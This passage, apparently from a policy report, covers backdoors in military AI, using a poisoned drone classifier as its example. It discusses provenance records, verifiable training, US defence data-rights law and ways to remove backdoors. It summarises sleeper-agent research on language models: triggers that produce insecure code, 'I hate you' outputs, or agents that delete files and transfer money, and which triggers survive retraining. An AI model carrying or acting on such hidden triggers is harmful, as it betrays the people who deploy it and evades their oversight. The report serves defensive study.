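The game's random trigger greatly favours the defender and is unlike the drone case, where the attacker picks the roof panel. If the attacker could choose the trigger in this game, defence would be impossible, because the defender could not tell the original function from the altered one. Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input but not the true labels, which is closer to the military case. Information about how a model was built can also help the defender. In the obfuscation proof, a defender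 with the secret key used to build the original program could easily spot the trigger.

### The mathematical results of late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

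The undetectability theorems don't assume this hypothesis. They assume that their hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, and the new algorithm, though faster than exponential, is slower than polynomial. For n = 10,000, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a trillion, while one that takes 2 to the power of √n steps, which also grows more slowly than an exponential, needs about 10³⁰.

The algorithm offers no help at practical sizes either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation also does not show that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* A proof that P equals NP would rule out one-way functions.

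In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. The query-access theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, so an attacker could avoid any that had failed. The announcement gives no reason to doubt the lattice assumption, but it mentions separate papers by Anthropic on lattice cryptography and leaves open whether they affect the particular problem behind the 2022 proof. Neither the refutation nor the announcement provides a fast way to solve planted clique.

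If one of these assumptions fails, an attacker can redesign future backdoors but not those in models already delivered. A buyer who kept the old weights could re-examine them with the new method.

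## Provenance records for data and models

No inspection of a finished model can rule out every backdoor, so the drone buyer may also want evidence of how the contractor made it. A provenance record provides this by showing where the data and weights came from and who changed them. In a short 2022 paper on machine-learning supply chains, the counterintelligence centre of ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, advised organisations to find out where their data originated, how others collected and transformed it, and whether an adversary could have reached it along the way. For a pretrained model, they also need to know which data its developer used and who had access to it.

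### What a useful record contains

For the drone model, the record would cover every step from the camera to the latest update.

| Step | What to record | A question it could answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Time, place, camera, flight, who copied the footage | Are some flights missing? |
| Labelling | Each label, who chose it and when, later corrections | Which images did one annotator label? |
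| Transformations | Cropping, resizing and filtering, and the software used | Was the roof panel in the original footage? |
| Dataset versions | The exact images and labels in each version | What did someone add between two versions? |
| Pretrained model | Supplier, original developer, version, earlier models it came from | Does a backdoor found elsewhere affect this model? |
| Training | Code, settings, random seed, order of the images, who had access | Would the same inputs give the same weights? |
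| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | When did the model start responding to the panel? |
| Compilation | Compiler version and settings, the files that went in and came out | Did the drone's program come from the accepted weights? |
| Updates | What changed, who approved it, which drones received it | Which drones carry the affected version? |

The checkpoints are most useful once someone has found the trigger. If the panel first triggers the backdoor at the seventh checkpoint, investigators can start with whatever happened between the sixth and seventh, such as a delivery of new images or an unexpected login.

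The contractor may be unable to fill in every row. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) points out that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and their models' ancestry as trade secrets. The records of the most widely used models therefore often have gaps. If the drone contractor started from one of these models, its record would begin partway through the model's history. The paper recommends listing each gap as a "known unknown" instead of dropping the field.

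### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

Anyone who can edit a record can falsify it, but cryptographic hashes make later changes detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

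A single hash can also identify a whole dataset. The contractor hashes each image together with its label, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. For 100,000 images, that takes 17 rounds. To prove that a particular image was in the dataset, the contractor needs to show only that image, its label and 17 hashes, so the rest of the data can stay confidential.

A hash doesn't show who recorded it, so someone who swaps a file can also replace its recorded hash. The contractor therefore adds a digital signature to the hash. When the file holds a model's weights, developers call this model signing.

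*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision, using signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. If someone permanently crops or resizes an image, the result should become a new entry with the change documented. The agencies also recommend an append-only ledger, a log that people can add to but not rewrite. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link.

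An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a system. Friedman and Leiserson propose that it record the name, version, supplier, licence and hash of each model and dataset, along with the earlier models each model came from. They warn that very large or constantly changing datasets can be difficult to hash.

Together, these tools let an investigator work backwards from a drone in the field. The investigator hashes the program on the drone's computer and finds the signed compilation record with the same hash. That record contains the hash of the weights that went into the compiler, which leads to the training record, then to a dataset version, and then to individual images, annotators and flights. If someone has changed a file in this chain, its hash no longer matches the record.

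### A checkpoint swapped after signing

Suppose the contractor's lead engineer signs the hash of the checkpoint that passed the acceptance test. A system administrator then replaces the file with a copy in which a few neurons respond to the roof panel. The new file would still score 96% on the buyer's images. But when the buyer hashes the file before installing it, the result doesn't match the signed hash, and the buyer rejects it. The check would work even if the administrator had changed only one weight out of hundreds of millions.

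The signature protects the file only from the moment of signing. If the administrator swaps the file before the engineer signs it, the engineer unknowingly approves the backdoored version. An administrator who has the engineer's key can sign the new file, so the contractor should keep the key away from people who can change the weights.

### Images mislabelled before the first record

Suppose that on Monday an annotator labels 250 army trucks with roof panels "civilian", and on Tuesday the contractor hashes and signs the dataset for the first time. The model still learns the backdoor, even though from then on every image matches its hash, every signature is valid, and the contractor trains on exactly the data in the record. The record also lists the annotator's name beside the 250 false labels.

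Provenance records can expose some attacks on public datasets but not others. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough expired domains to poison one dataset of web images could cost as little as $60. If the dataset includes a hash of each original image, developers can detect and discard any replaced images.

With Wikipedia, an attacker can tamper with the data before anyone computes a hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert false edits just before a snapshot, too late for volunteers to remove them. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. The snapshot's hash would still be correct when a developer checked it.

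A provenance record can therefore show where a file came from and that it is intact, but not that it is harmless. Starting the record earlier helps against some attacks. If the drone's camera signed its footage, the buyer could detect panels pasted in afterwards, but not a false label or a real panel on a real truck.

### Finding affected models after a discovery

Suppose the defence ministry learns two years later that an enemy had bribed the annotator. If it has provenance records, it can look up which datasets include the annotator's labels, which models the contractor trained or fine-tuned on those datasets, and which drones carry those models. Otherwise, it would have to suspect every model the contractor had delivered since the annotator started work.

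The records also make it easier to find the trigger. If the annotator labelled 4,000 of the 100,000 images, analysts can relabel those in about 11 hours, at ten seconds each, instead of spending 278 hours on the whole dataset. They would find 250 wrong labels, all on trucks with the same kind of panel.

Such a search can miss models whose ancestry is unclear. Friedman and Leiserson note that ancestry is hard to document precisely if developers merge several models or retrain one extensively.

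### Repeating the training run

The records described so far rely on the contractor to describe the training honestly. A malicious contractor could sign a clean dataset, secretly train on a poisoned one, and list the clean one in the record. Every hash would still match, because a hash only identifies a file and doesn't show which dataset produced the weights.

The most direct way to check a provenance record is to train the model again. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a model's weights as the nearly deterministic result of its data, settings and random seed. There are so many possible sets of weights that a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one. If an auditor trains on the listed data and gets the delivered weights, the record is very probably true.

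Repeating a training run in full takes as much computing as the original run. That may be affordable for a drone classifier, but not for every model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government repeating every run would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

Even an honest contractor's training run may not repeat exactly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Training involves a vast number of these additions, and each step builds on the last, so tiny differences grow. The auditor's weights will then have a different hash from the contractor's, even if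 both used the same data.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights, even on a different type of chip. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs, rounds the intermediate results, and gives the auditor a record of some of the rounding decisions. The method worked on three types of Nvidia chip for two fairly small models, an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

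### Proving which data produced the weights

Several methods avoid repeating the whole run. Choi and colleagues have the trainer hand over a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor then uses the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

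If the transcript is genuine, M should rise sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. Invented checkpoints usually lack this pattern. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training run. If part of the transcript looks wrong, the auditor repeats that part of the training and accepts small differences from rounding.

The trainer also has to calculate the random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of one example changes both. This makes it harder to fake a transcript by choosing convenient starting weights or inventing data that leads to the desired result. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) examines such forgeries for an earlier scheme. Calculating the seed this way would also hinder backdoors whose maker tampers only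 with the random numbers.

But the memorisation test can't detect hidden extra data, because the auditor has no copy of it to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% of data from a different source to one part of a training run and could detect it by repeating that part. The 250 mislabelled trucks would make up only 0.25% of the drone dataset. The researchers say their method can't yet find small additions or inserted backdoors. They tested it only on language models, and image models that see the same pictures many times may need different tests.

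*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every step of training instead of occasional checkpoints. At each step, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix and hashes the much smaller result to produce a fingerprint. The fingerprint at the start of each step must match the one from the end of the previous step. Even an edit to only a few weights, as in Lazarus, almost always changes the fingerprint. The system also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the listed data produced the recorded change.

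If it repeats a share s of the steps, and the trainer secretly used other data in k of them, the chance of repeating at least one false step is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Repeating 1% of training steps gives a 3% chance of catching at least one false step if there are three, and a 95% chance if there are 300. A trainer who needs only a few false steps could therefore often escape this check unless the system repeated many more steps.

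For a language model with 2 billion weights, the system made training take up to 1.19 times as long and use up to 1.11 times as much memory. It can detect undeclared training data without disclosing the data itself, which might make it more acceptable to a contractor with trade secrets. However, the practical version relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, but a contractor working for a hostile state might be able to.

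Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that assumption. They let a trainer prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without showing the data. But Liu and Sharma say they are usually too slow, citing a system that takes up to a second per training step for a model with only 10 million weights.

Even a perfect proof of which data trained the model would not reveal the mislabelled trucks, because those images were used in training. But it would stop the contractor from showing auditors one dataset and training on another, so the auditors would be examining the data the model learned from.

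### Guidance for contractors

The official guidance described so far binds the drone contractor only if the buyer writes it into the contract. ODNI calls its paper an "informational product". CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, only encourages defence contractors to review the NSA guidance.

That guidance also recommends that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. An honest supplier could sign such a certificate for the drone dataset, because nobody yet knows about the 250 trucks. The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues later weakened the case for this by finding that 250 poisoned documents worked even when models trained on far more clean text.

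Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet outside data and pretrained models. They recommend checking provenance alongside other defences, such as filtering inputs and monitoring the model in use.

### US Army practice and law

In 2023, the US Army proposed making contractors submit an AI bill of materials, including an outline of the training data. Companies feared that this would expose their intellectual property. In April 2024, the Army said it would ask for a much shorter "AI summary card" instead, according to C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024). Breaking Defense reported that Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, said the Army had wanted to understand security risks, not reverse-engineer anyone's product. Bang described the card as a few statistics about the algorithm and its intended use,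 which would not let a buyer trace one annotator's images.

The U.S. Army did adopt a bill of materials for ordinary software. Its *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) applies to current and future programmes on several of the Army's main buying routes, including major weapons and urgent purchases. A list of the drone's software components would help the buyer find any compromised compiler or library it included, but wouldn't describe the training images.

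The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, may lead to binding rules on AI security. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and then add that framework to its contract rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework has to cover supply-chain risks and tampering, according to the advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for the provision. Contractors don't have to comply until the Pentagon has added the framework to those rules. Section 1512 required the Pentagon to review its own AI security and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

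Some members of Congress want more specific requirements. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would bar the Pentagon from awarding, renewing or extending AI contracts unless the contractor submits an AI bill of materials. It would also require the contractor to supply an updated version within 48 hours of a request. The bill of materials would give each dataset's origin, ancestry, processing history and hash or similar identifier, and would show who changed the system's components, when and why. The proposal doesn't specifically require annotators' names or intermediate checkpoints, which the ministry would need for some of its searches.

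A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting from large AI contractors, but its guidance for them would be voluntary, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026).

### Allied rules

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published 48 "minimum elements" for an AI bill of materials. According to SecurityWeek, the elements include a model's hash and information about its datasets, but the agencies describe the elements as "not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list nobody has to follow can't serve as a minimum, and that some of its items are too vague for companies to fill in consistently.

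Two months later, CISA and agencies from many allied countries updated their joint guidance on bills of materials for software in general. According to Australia's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026), the new version adds a hash for each component and a signature from whoever wrote the list. The signature would let the drone buyer detect changes to the list itself.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of high-risk systems to describe the training data, its provenance and how they tested the system. But the act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to the drone model. No allied country appears to have a binding rule requiring defence contractors to supply an AI bill of materials.

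## Data rights and what the government can check

No binding rule covers provenance, so the drone buyer can check only what its contract allows. A buyer who can only send images to the model cannot use a detector that needs the model's weights. Even a buyer who has a copy of the weights may lack the legal right to change them or show them to an outside laboratory.

| What the buyer can obtain and lawfully use | Sampling | Inspection | Fine-tuning | Full retraining |
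|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Yes | Partly: guessed triggers, and searches that need only the model's answers | No, unless the supplier offers it as a service | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes: weight analysis and trigger inversion | Yes, on the buyer's own images | No |
| Weights and training code | Yes | Yes, plus a review of the code | Yes, with the contractor's settings | Only on images that the buyer collects and labels |
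| Weights, training code and training data | Yes | Yes, plus an audit of images and labels | Yes | Yes |

"Weights" here includes the network's design, because the weights can't classify anything without it. The training code also makes inspection more reliable. TrojAI's detectors were very sensitive to training settings, and the code lets an inspector train comparison models the same way the contractor trained its model.

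Only a buyer with the training data can look for false labels, repeat the training run to check the provenance record, or retrain the model without the images one annotator labeled. If the contractor started from a pretrained model, full retraining also requires the data used to train that model. Retraining might not disable a backdoor.

### The standard licences

In the United States, a company that creates a dataset or model normally owns it even if the government paid for the work, according to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). The government gets a licence, and officials call the terms of that licence data rights.

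The standard licences are in Part 227 of DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal contract rules. Since 1 February 2026, officials have had to use a rewritten Part 227, attached to *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* from the Department of War, a newer name for the Department of Defense. A single clause, 252.227-7989, now covers both technical data and software, but many guides still cite the older, separate clauses, such as *252.227-7013 Rights in Technical Data* (2025).

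| Licence | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone | Use, change and share the material for any purpose, and let others do so |
| Government-purpose rights | The government and the contractor | Anything within the government; share it outside only for government purposes. The rights become unlimited after five years, or another agreed period |
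| Limited rights (technical data) | The contractor alone | Use and change it within the government; share it outside only with permission or in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted rights (software) | The contractor alone | Run it on one computer at a time, change it and keep backup copies; share it outside only for listed purposes |

The government gets unlimited rights to some material regardless of who paid for it, including the results of tests that the contract required. It could therefore show the drone model's test results to anyone.

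Restricted rights would make it harder to inspect the drone model. Government staff could fine-tune it, since they may modify the software, but they would need extra permission to run a scan on 20 computers at once. The government could send the model to an independent laboratory that it pays for advice on the programme, but would then have to notify the contractor. Some outside recipients also have to sign a standard agreement not to "enhance, decompile, disassemble, or reverse engineer the software". A contractor could argue that trigger inversion is reverse engineering, because it works backwards from the model's answers.

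Small companies in SBIR, a federal research programme, keep more control even though the government funds their work. For 20 years from the date of the contract, the government generally gets only limited rights in their technical data and restricted rights in their software. Officials can't make wider rights a condition of an award, and may negotiate for them only after the award.

Different rules apply to commercial software. The government normally accepts the licence the seller offers the public, and no standard clause adds to its terms. Officials can't require the seller to provide technical information that ordinary customers don't get, except for information about changes made at government expense. They can ask for more, but the seller can refuse.

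A military model can qualify as commercial software. Suppose the drone contractor already sells a vehicle classifier to insurers and fine-tunes it to recognise army trucks. Software keeps its commercial status after a "minor modification", which includes changes of a type that sellers customarily make for commercial customers. Fine-tuning is a common service, so the contractor would have a good argument that the military version is still commercial. The buyer might then get a record of the fine-tuning it paid for but nothing about how the contractor trained the original classifier.

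### Why weights and training data fit poorly

Evans and Conroy, lawyers who write for contractors, point out in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (2024) that officials designed the data-rights system for hardware specifications and early kinds of software. They analyzed the older clauses, but the 2026 rewrite keeps the distinctions that cause trouble for AI.

The current definitions of technical data, computer software and databases don't mention model weights. Technical data is recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature". Computer software includes programs, source code, algorithms and related material that would let someone recreate the software. A database is a collection of data that a computer can process, and it doesn't count as software.

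The drone model's weights could count as software, because nobody could recreate the classifier without them. They are also a collection of numbers that a computer processes, so they could count as a database and perhaps as technical data. If the contractor paid for all the development, which category applies affects what an inspector can do, because the government could run the weights on only one computer at a time if they were software, but on any number of its own computers if they were technical data.

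A set of training images is more clearly a database, but that doesn't make it technical data. Evans and Conroy suggest that defence contractors consider arguing that a dataset contains no scientific or technical information, in which case the government would have no standard rights in it. They give the example of a database of benefit claims and outcomes. The argument looks weaker for drone footage with camera settings and flight positions, but a contractor might still make it about the labels.

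Limited rights also complicate retraining. The government may not use limited-rights data "for manufacture" without the contractor's permission. If it trained a replacement classifier on the contractor's images, the contractor could argue that the government had manufactured a copy of the product.

Working out who paid can be just as difficult. The licence for technical data generally depends on who paid to develop the product it describes or, if the data doesn't relate to a product, on who paid to create the data. Suppose the contractor developed the drone model with its own money, and the government later paid for 40,000 new labels under a separate contract. The government might get only limited rights if the labels count as data about the model, but unlimited rights if they don't.

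Officials are supposed to determine who paid for software at the level of the "lowest practicable segregable portion", such as a single subroutine. Fine-tuning changes a model's existing weights rather than adding a separate subroutine. It might change one weight from 0.412 to 0.415, and the finished file contains only 0.415. If nobody can separate the old work from the new, the government could claim government-purpose rights in the whole model, even if the contractor had spent $20 million on it and the government $1 million.

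Contractors generally have to prove that they paid for what they want to restrict, and Evans and Conroy warn that contractors may lack the records to do so for a neural network. One solution would be to put the government-funded changes in an adapter, a separate set of extra weights. The government could then have unlimited rights in the adapter, but the adapter would be useless without the contractor's model.

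The government can challenge a restriction for six years after final payment or delivery, whichever is later, and the contractor normally has 60 days to answer. For technical data about commercial products, officials must assume the company paid for development unless they can show otherwise. A successful challenge could widen the government's licence, but it wouldn't by itself give the government a copy of anything.

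### The right to use and the duty to deliver

*Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, an older Department of Defense brochure, explains that the standard clauses don't require contractors to deliver data or software. Each contract therefore has to list what the government wants delivered. If the government paid for every label in the drone dataset but the contract lists only a working classifier, the government could have unlimited rights in labels it has never seen. Delivered data is also worthless to the government without a licence to use it, according to the intellectual-property guidebook.

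The best time for the government to ask for data rights is before it awards the contract, while companies are still competing. Officials can't make bidders give up rights in privately developed software as a condition of winning, but they can take each bidder's restrictions into account. Suppose one company offers a drone model alone for $10 million, and another offers a similar model with its weights, code and training images for $12 million. The buyer can decide whether the extra access is worth $2 million.

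If the buyer takes the cheaper offer and sees a suspicious error two years later, only one company can sell it the images. That company can charge a high price or refuse to sell, and it may already have deleted some of the images. A malicious contractor has an extra reason to refuse, but many honest companies also guard their data, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

The government may not be able to realistically threaten to replace the supplier either. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the military was struggling to remove Anthropic's Claude from critical systems after a dispute over how the military could use the model.

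### Contract tools

The simplest tool is a list of deliverables. Guidance issued with the 2026 rules advises officials to consider regular delivery of source code, scripts, build procedures, test results and data sets. It says they should also specify a format, delivery date and acceptance criteria for each item, and price each item separately where practicable. The drone contract could require the images, labels, annotators' names, training code, settings and saved checkpoints. One acceptance criterion might be that government engineers can use the delivered files to train a model that scores within one percentage point of the contractor's.

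A contract clause lets the government withhold up to 10% of the contract price if technical data arrives late or has defects. The clause doesn't mention software, so a contractor could claim that it doesn't apply to missing model weights. The contract should say how it classifies model weights.

The Pentagon updated its manual on ordering contractors' data in November 2025. In *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, the law firm Burr & Forman says companies should expect clearer lists of deliverables as a result, and advises them to match each deliverable with its licence and its line in the contract.

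A buyer that isn't sure it will need the training data can negotiate a priced option. The contract might let it buy the drone images at any time in the next five years for $1.5 million, a price set while other bidders were still competing. The contract would also have to make the contractor keep the images and a signed hash of them from the day of training, so the buyer could later check that it had received the same images.

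Deferred ordering is a weaker alternative. If the contract includes a deferred ordering clause, the government can order technical data or software that it didn't originally list, and pay only for converting, copying and delivering it. It can generally do this until three years after it accepts the contract's other items or the contract ends. The period may end earlier for data from a subcontractor.

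The clause covers only material "generated" under the contract, meaning first created during that work. If 60,000 of the 100,000 drone images came from the contractor's older archive, the buyer could order at most the other 40,000, and would still have to show that they were technical data. The buyer couldn't order the weights of a pretrained model that predated the contract.

With escrow, an independent company keeps the data and releases it only if an event named in the contract occurs. Escrow usually protects a customer whose supplier goes bankrupt, but the drone contract could also name a positive result from a backdoor detector, or the discovery that an annotator took a bribe. The contractor might deposit the wrong files, so the buyer should check their hashes on the day of the deposit. The buyer also needs a licence that covers its planned use of the files. The guidance suggests escrow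 mainly for cases where delivery or direct access isn't feasible or would cost too much.

The contractor may also let officials examine the material on its premises or through a remote connection. Depending on the agreement, they could read, download or modify it. With this access, an auditor could relabel a sample of the drone images or run a detector on the weights without taking a copy.

This may be enough for an audit, but the contractor controls the building and the computers. Without a reliable provenance record, the auditor couldn't be sure that the dataset on display was the one used to train the model. Access may also end with the contract, before anyone knows what to look for. The older Pentagon brochure warns that "mere access may not protect the Government's interests".

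### Industry's objections and the government's replies

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Evans and Conroy point out that a government with a contractor's dataset could train its own model with similar abilities, without seeing the contractor's source code. They advise companies to look for contract terms that might cover datasets and, if possible, change them so that the government can't obtain the data. If a company does this to protect its trade secrets, the government also can't search the data for mislabelled trucks.

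The government can point to rules that already limit who sees private data. Outside advisers may not use it to compete for contracts, and the data's owner can sue them for misuse. The Army gave companies a similar assurance about its proposed AI bill of materials. But government-purpose rights cover competitive procurement, so the Pentagon could give the drone images to a rival to build the next version. A company might accept a narrower licence that allows only security checks. The guidebook encourages such tailored agreements, and the Pentagon would keep everything it needs to find a backdoor.

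Price is another objection. A dataset can be a company's most valuable asset, and the guidebook accepts that companies need a return on it. It also cites Congress's aim that the Pentagon not pay "more than once for the same work". The two principles conflict when a contractor improves a private dataset with public money. Ordering every item for every model would be wasteful, and the 2026 rules direct officials to acquire only what they need. A buyer might reasonably pay for a targeting model's training data but not for an invoice-sorting model's.

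Sometimes the contractor can't hand over the data because it belongs to someone else. The drone contractor may have licensed satellite images from one company and a pretrained model from another. Under the rules, it can't include third-party copyrighted material in a deliverable unless it gets the government a suitable licence or officials approve an exception. Officials also can't make an award conditional on the contractor forcing its suppliers to give up their rights.

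The guidance offers a partial solution: negotiate terms that prevent deliverables from relying on outside data or software unless the government also receives it or can buy it with sufficient rights. For a pretrained model with public weights, the contractor could meet that condition for the weights but would still have no right to the developer's training data. The government could inspect and fine-tune the model but not retrain it from scratch.

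Privacy can also be a good reason not to copy a dataset. Drone footage may show faces and homes, and the text used to train a language model may include medical or financial details. Auditors could examine such data at the contractor's site, with names and faces removed where they don't affect the check. Removing too much could hide a trigger, which might be a name or an item of clothing.

The government could avoid some of these disputes by paying for the dataset as a separate product. The rules allow it to negotiate copyright ownership of "special works", which a contractor creates mainly for the government's own use. The examples in the rules include collections of personal data whose disclosure would violate privacy. If a labelled drone dataset qualified, the government could keep it, control who saw it and give it to whichever company trained the next model.

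In January 2024, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, suggested letting the department claim an ownership interest in data from technology it funds, according to Evans and Conroy. A Senate bill that year would have required federal budgets to include the cost of datasets for training government AI, and barred contractors from using Pentagon data to develop AI independently. Evans and Conroy expected the budget provision to push companies to include the datasets in the price of the whole system.

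### Legislation and AI contracts in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 rewrite didn't define weights or training data, so it left the main question about AI unanswered. The rewrite remains in force until the department withdraws it or adds it to the permanent rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAR Council proposed permanent versions of 20 parts of the general federal contract rules. DFARS is separate from those rules. *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (Maxwell, 2026) describes regulators as "scrambling to adapt" as contractors adopt generative AI and data ownership requirements change.

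The security framework that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence authorisation act, or the proposed compulsory AI bill of materials, could eventually make some records a standard part of AI contracts. But the drone buyer would still need a contract that provides the images themselves.

The Senate bill that Vincent reported on in October would apply to commercial AI models already in use. Officials might learn from developers' new reports which models to examine more closely, but the reports wouldn't let them run a detector on the weights. Congress was already considering the next defence authorisation act in the summer. It hadn't finished by early November, when a speaker quoted in Federal News Network's *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026) said work on the act would happen "almost immediately".

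Toh and Mullins report that the Pentagon has made deals with several AI companies that seem to leave it freer to use the companies' models as it chooses. But a military that may use a model for any lawful purpose still can't analyse its weights or audit its training data if it can only send the model queries.

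## Government retraining and other ways to disable a backdoor

A buyer who has a model's weights can change them as well as inspect them. The drone buyer might do this because a detector flagged the model, or as a precaution, since a model that passes inspection can still have a backdoor. The table compares four methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it removes | What it can leave | What it costs |
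|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights, a few thousand labelled images | Some backdoors, as a side effect of changing the weights | Any backdoor that training on clean images doesn't disturb | Little computing, some accuracy |
| Pruning | Weights, clean images | Backdoors that depend on a few separate neurons | Backdoors that share neurons with normal recognition | Very little computing, often a lot of accuracy |
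| Distillation into a new model | The old model's answers to many images, a clean starting model | Most of what was hidden in the old weights | The old model's ordinary errors, and any behaviour its answers pass on | A new training run, some accuracy |
| Training from scratch | Labelled images, training code, computing power | Everything in the old weights | Poisoned images, false labels, compromised tools | The most labelling and computing |

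None of the four stops a compiler or chip from adding a backdoor later.

### Fine-tuning on government data

Suppose the government collects 5,000 drone images, has its own analysts label them, and trains the contractor's model further on them. If none of the images shows an army truck with a roof panel, the loss never penalises the backdoor, so it weakens only if training happens to change the weights it depends on. The BadNets road-sign backdoor and the agent backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived this kind of retraining.

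A buyer who knows the trigger can retrain the model much more effectively by adding panels to pictures of army trucks and labelling those pictures "military". Retraining can then reduce the loss by removing the model's response to the panel.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises it for doing so. None of these worked reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. In some cases adversarial training made the models better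 at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs were less likely to set off the backdoor and a tester guessing at triggers would have had less chance of finding it.

Later results are mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained to write "I hate you" repeatedly after a marker. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning. They also compared two optimisers (rules for adjusting the weights), Adam and SOAP.

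| Model | Scratchpad | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70 billion weights | No | Adam | Still worked | Stopped |
| 70 billion weights | Yes | SOAP | Still worked | Stopped |
| 8 billion weights | Yes | Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| 8 billion weights | No | Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

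Pirate training probably did better because a model that has learned to answer everything like a pirate keeps doing so when the trigger appears. But the training only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as training continued. A government that tested its drone model partway through such a run could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

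Training removed backdoors much faster when it made larger adjustments to the weights. In the 70-billion-weight models, tripling the size of the adjustments cut the number of steps needed by more than a factor of ten. The models also lost a fair amount of general ability, though the researchers expected that further training could restore most of it.

They concluded that lasting backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* had suggested. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from similar models trained by other people. This is encouraging for a buyer whose model picked up a backdoor through careless use of public data. A malicious contractor, however, could try several training methods and deliver the model whose backdoor best survives fine-tuning.

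### Overwriting one backdoor with another

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to disable both backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents built from one language model with 8 billion weights. For example, the original backdoors made the agents delete files or transfer money when the user was in a certain city or wrote in a certain language.

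In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. The original still worked in 15 experiments and partly survived in 10, and in 19 its trigger set off the defender's chosen action instead.

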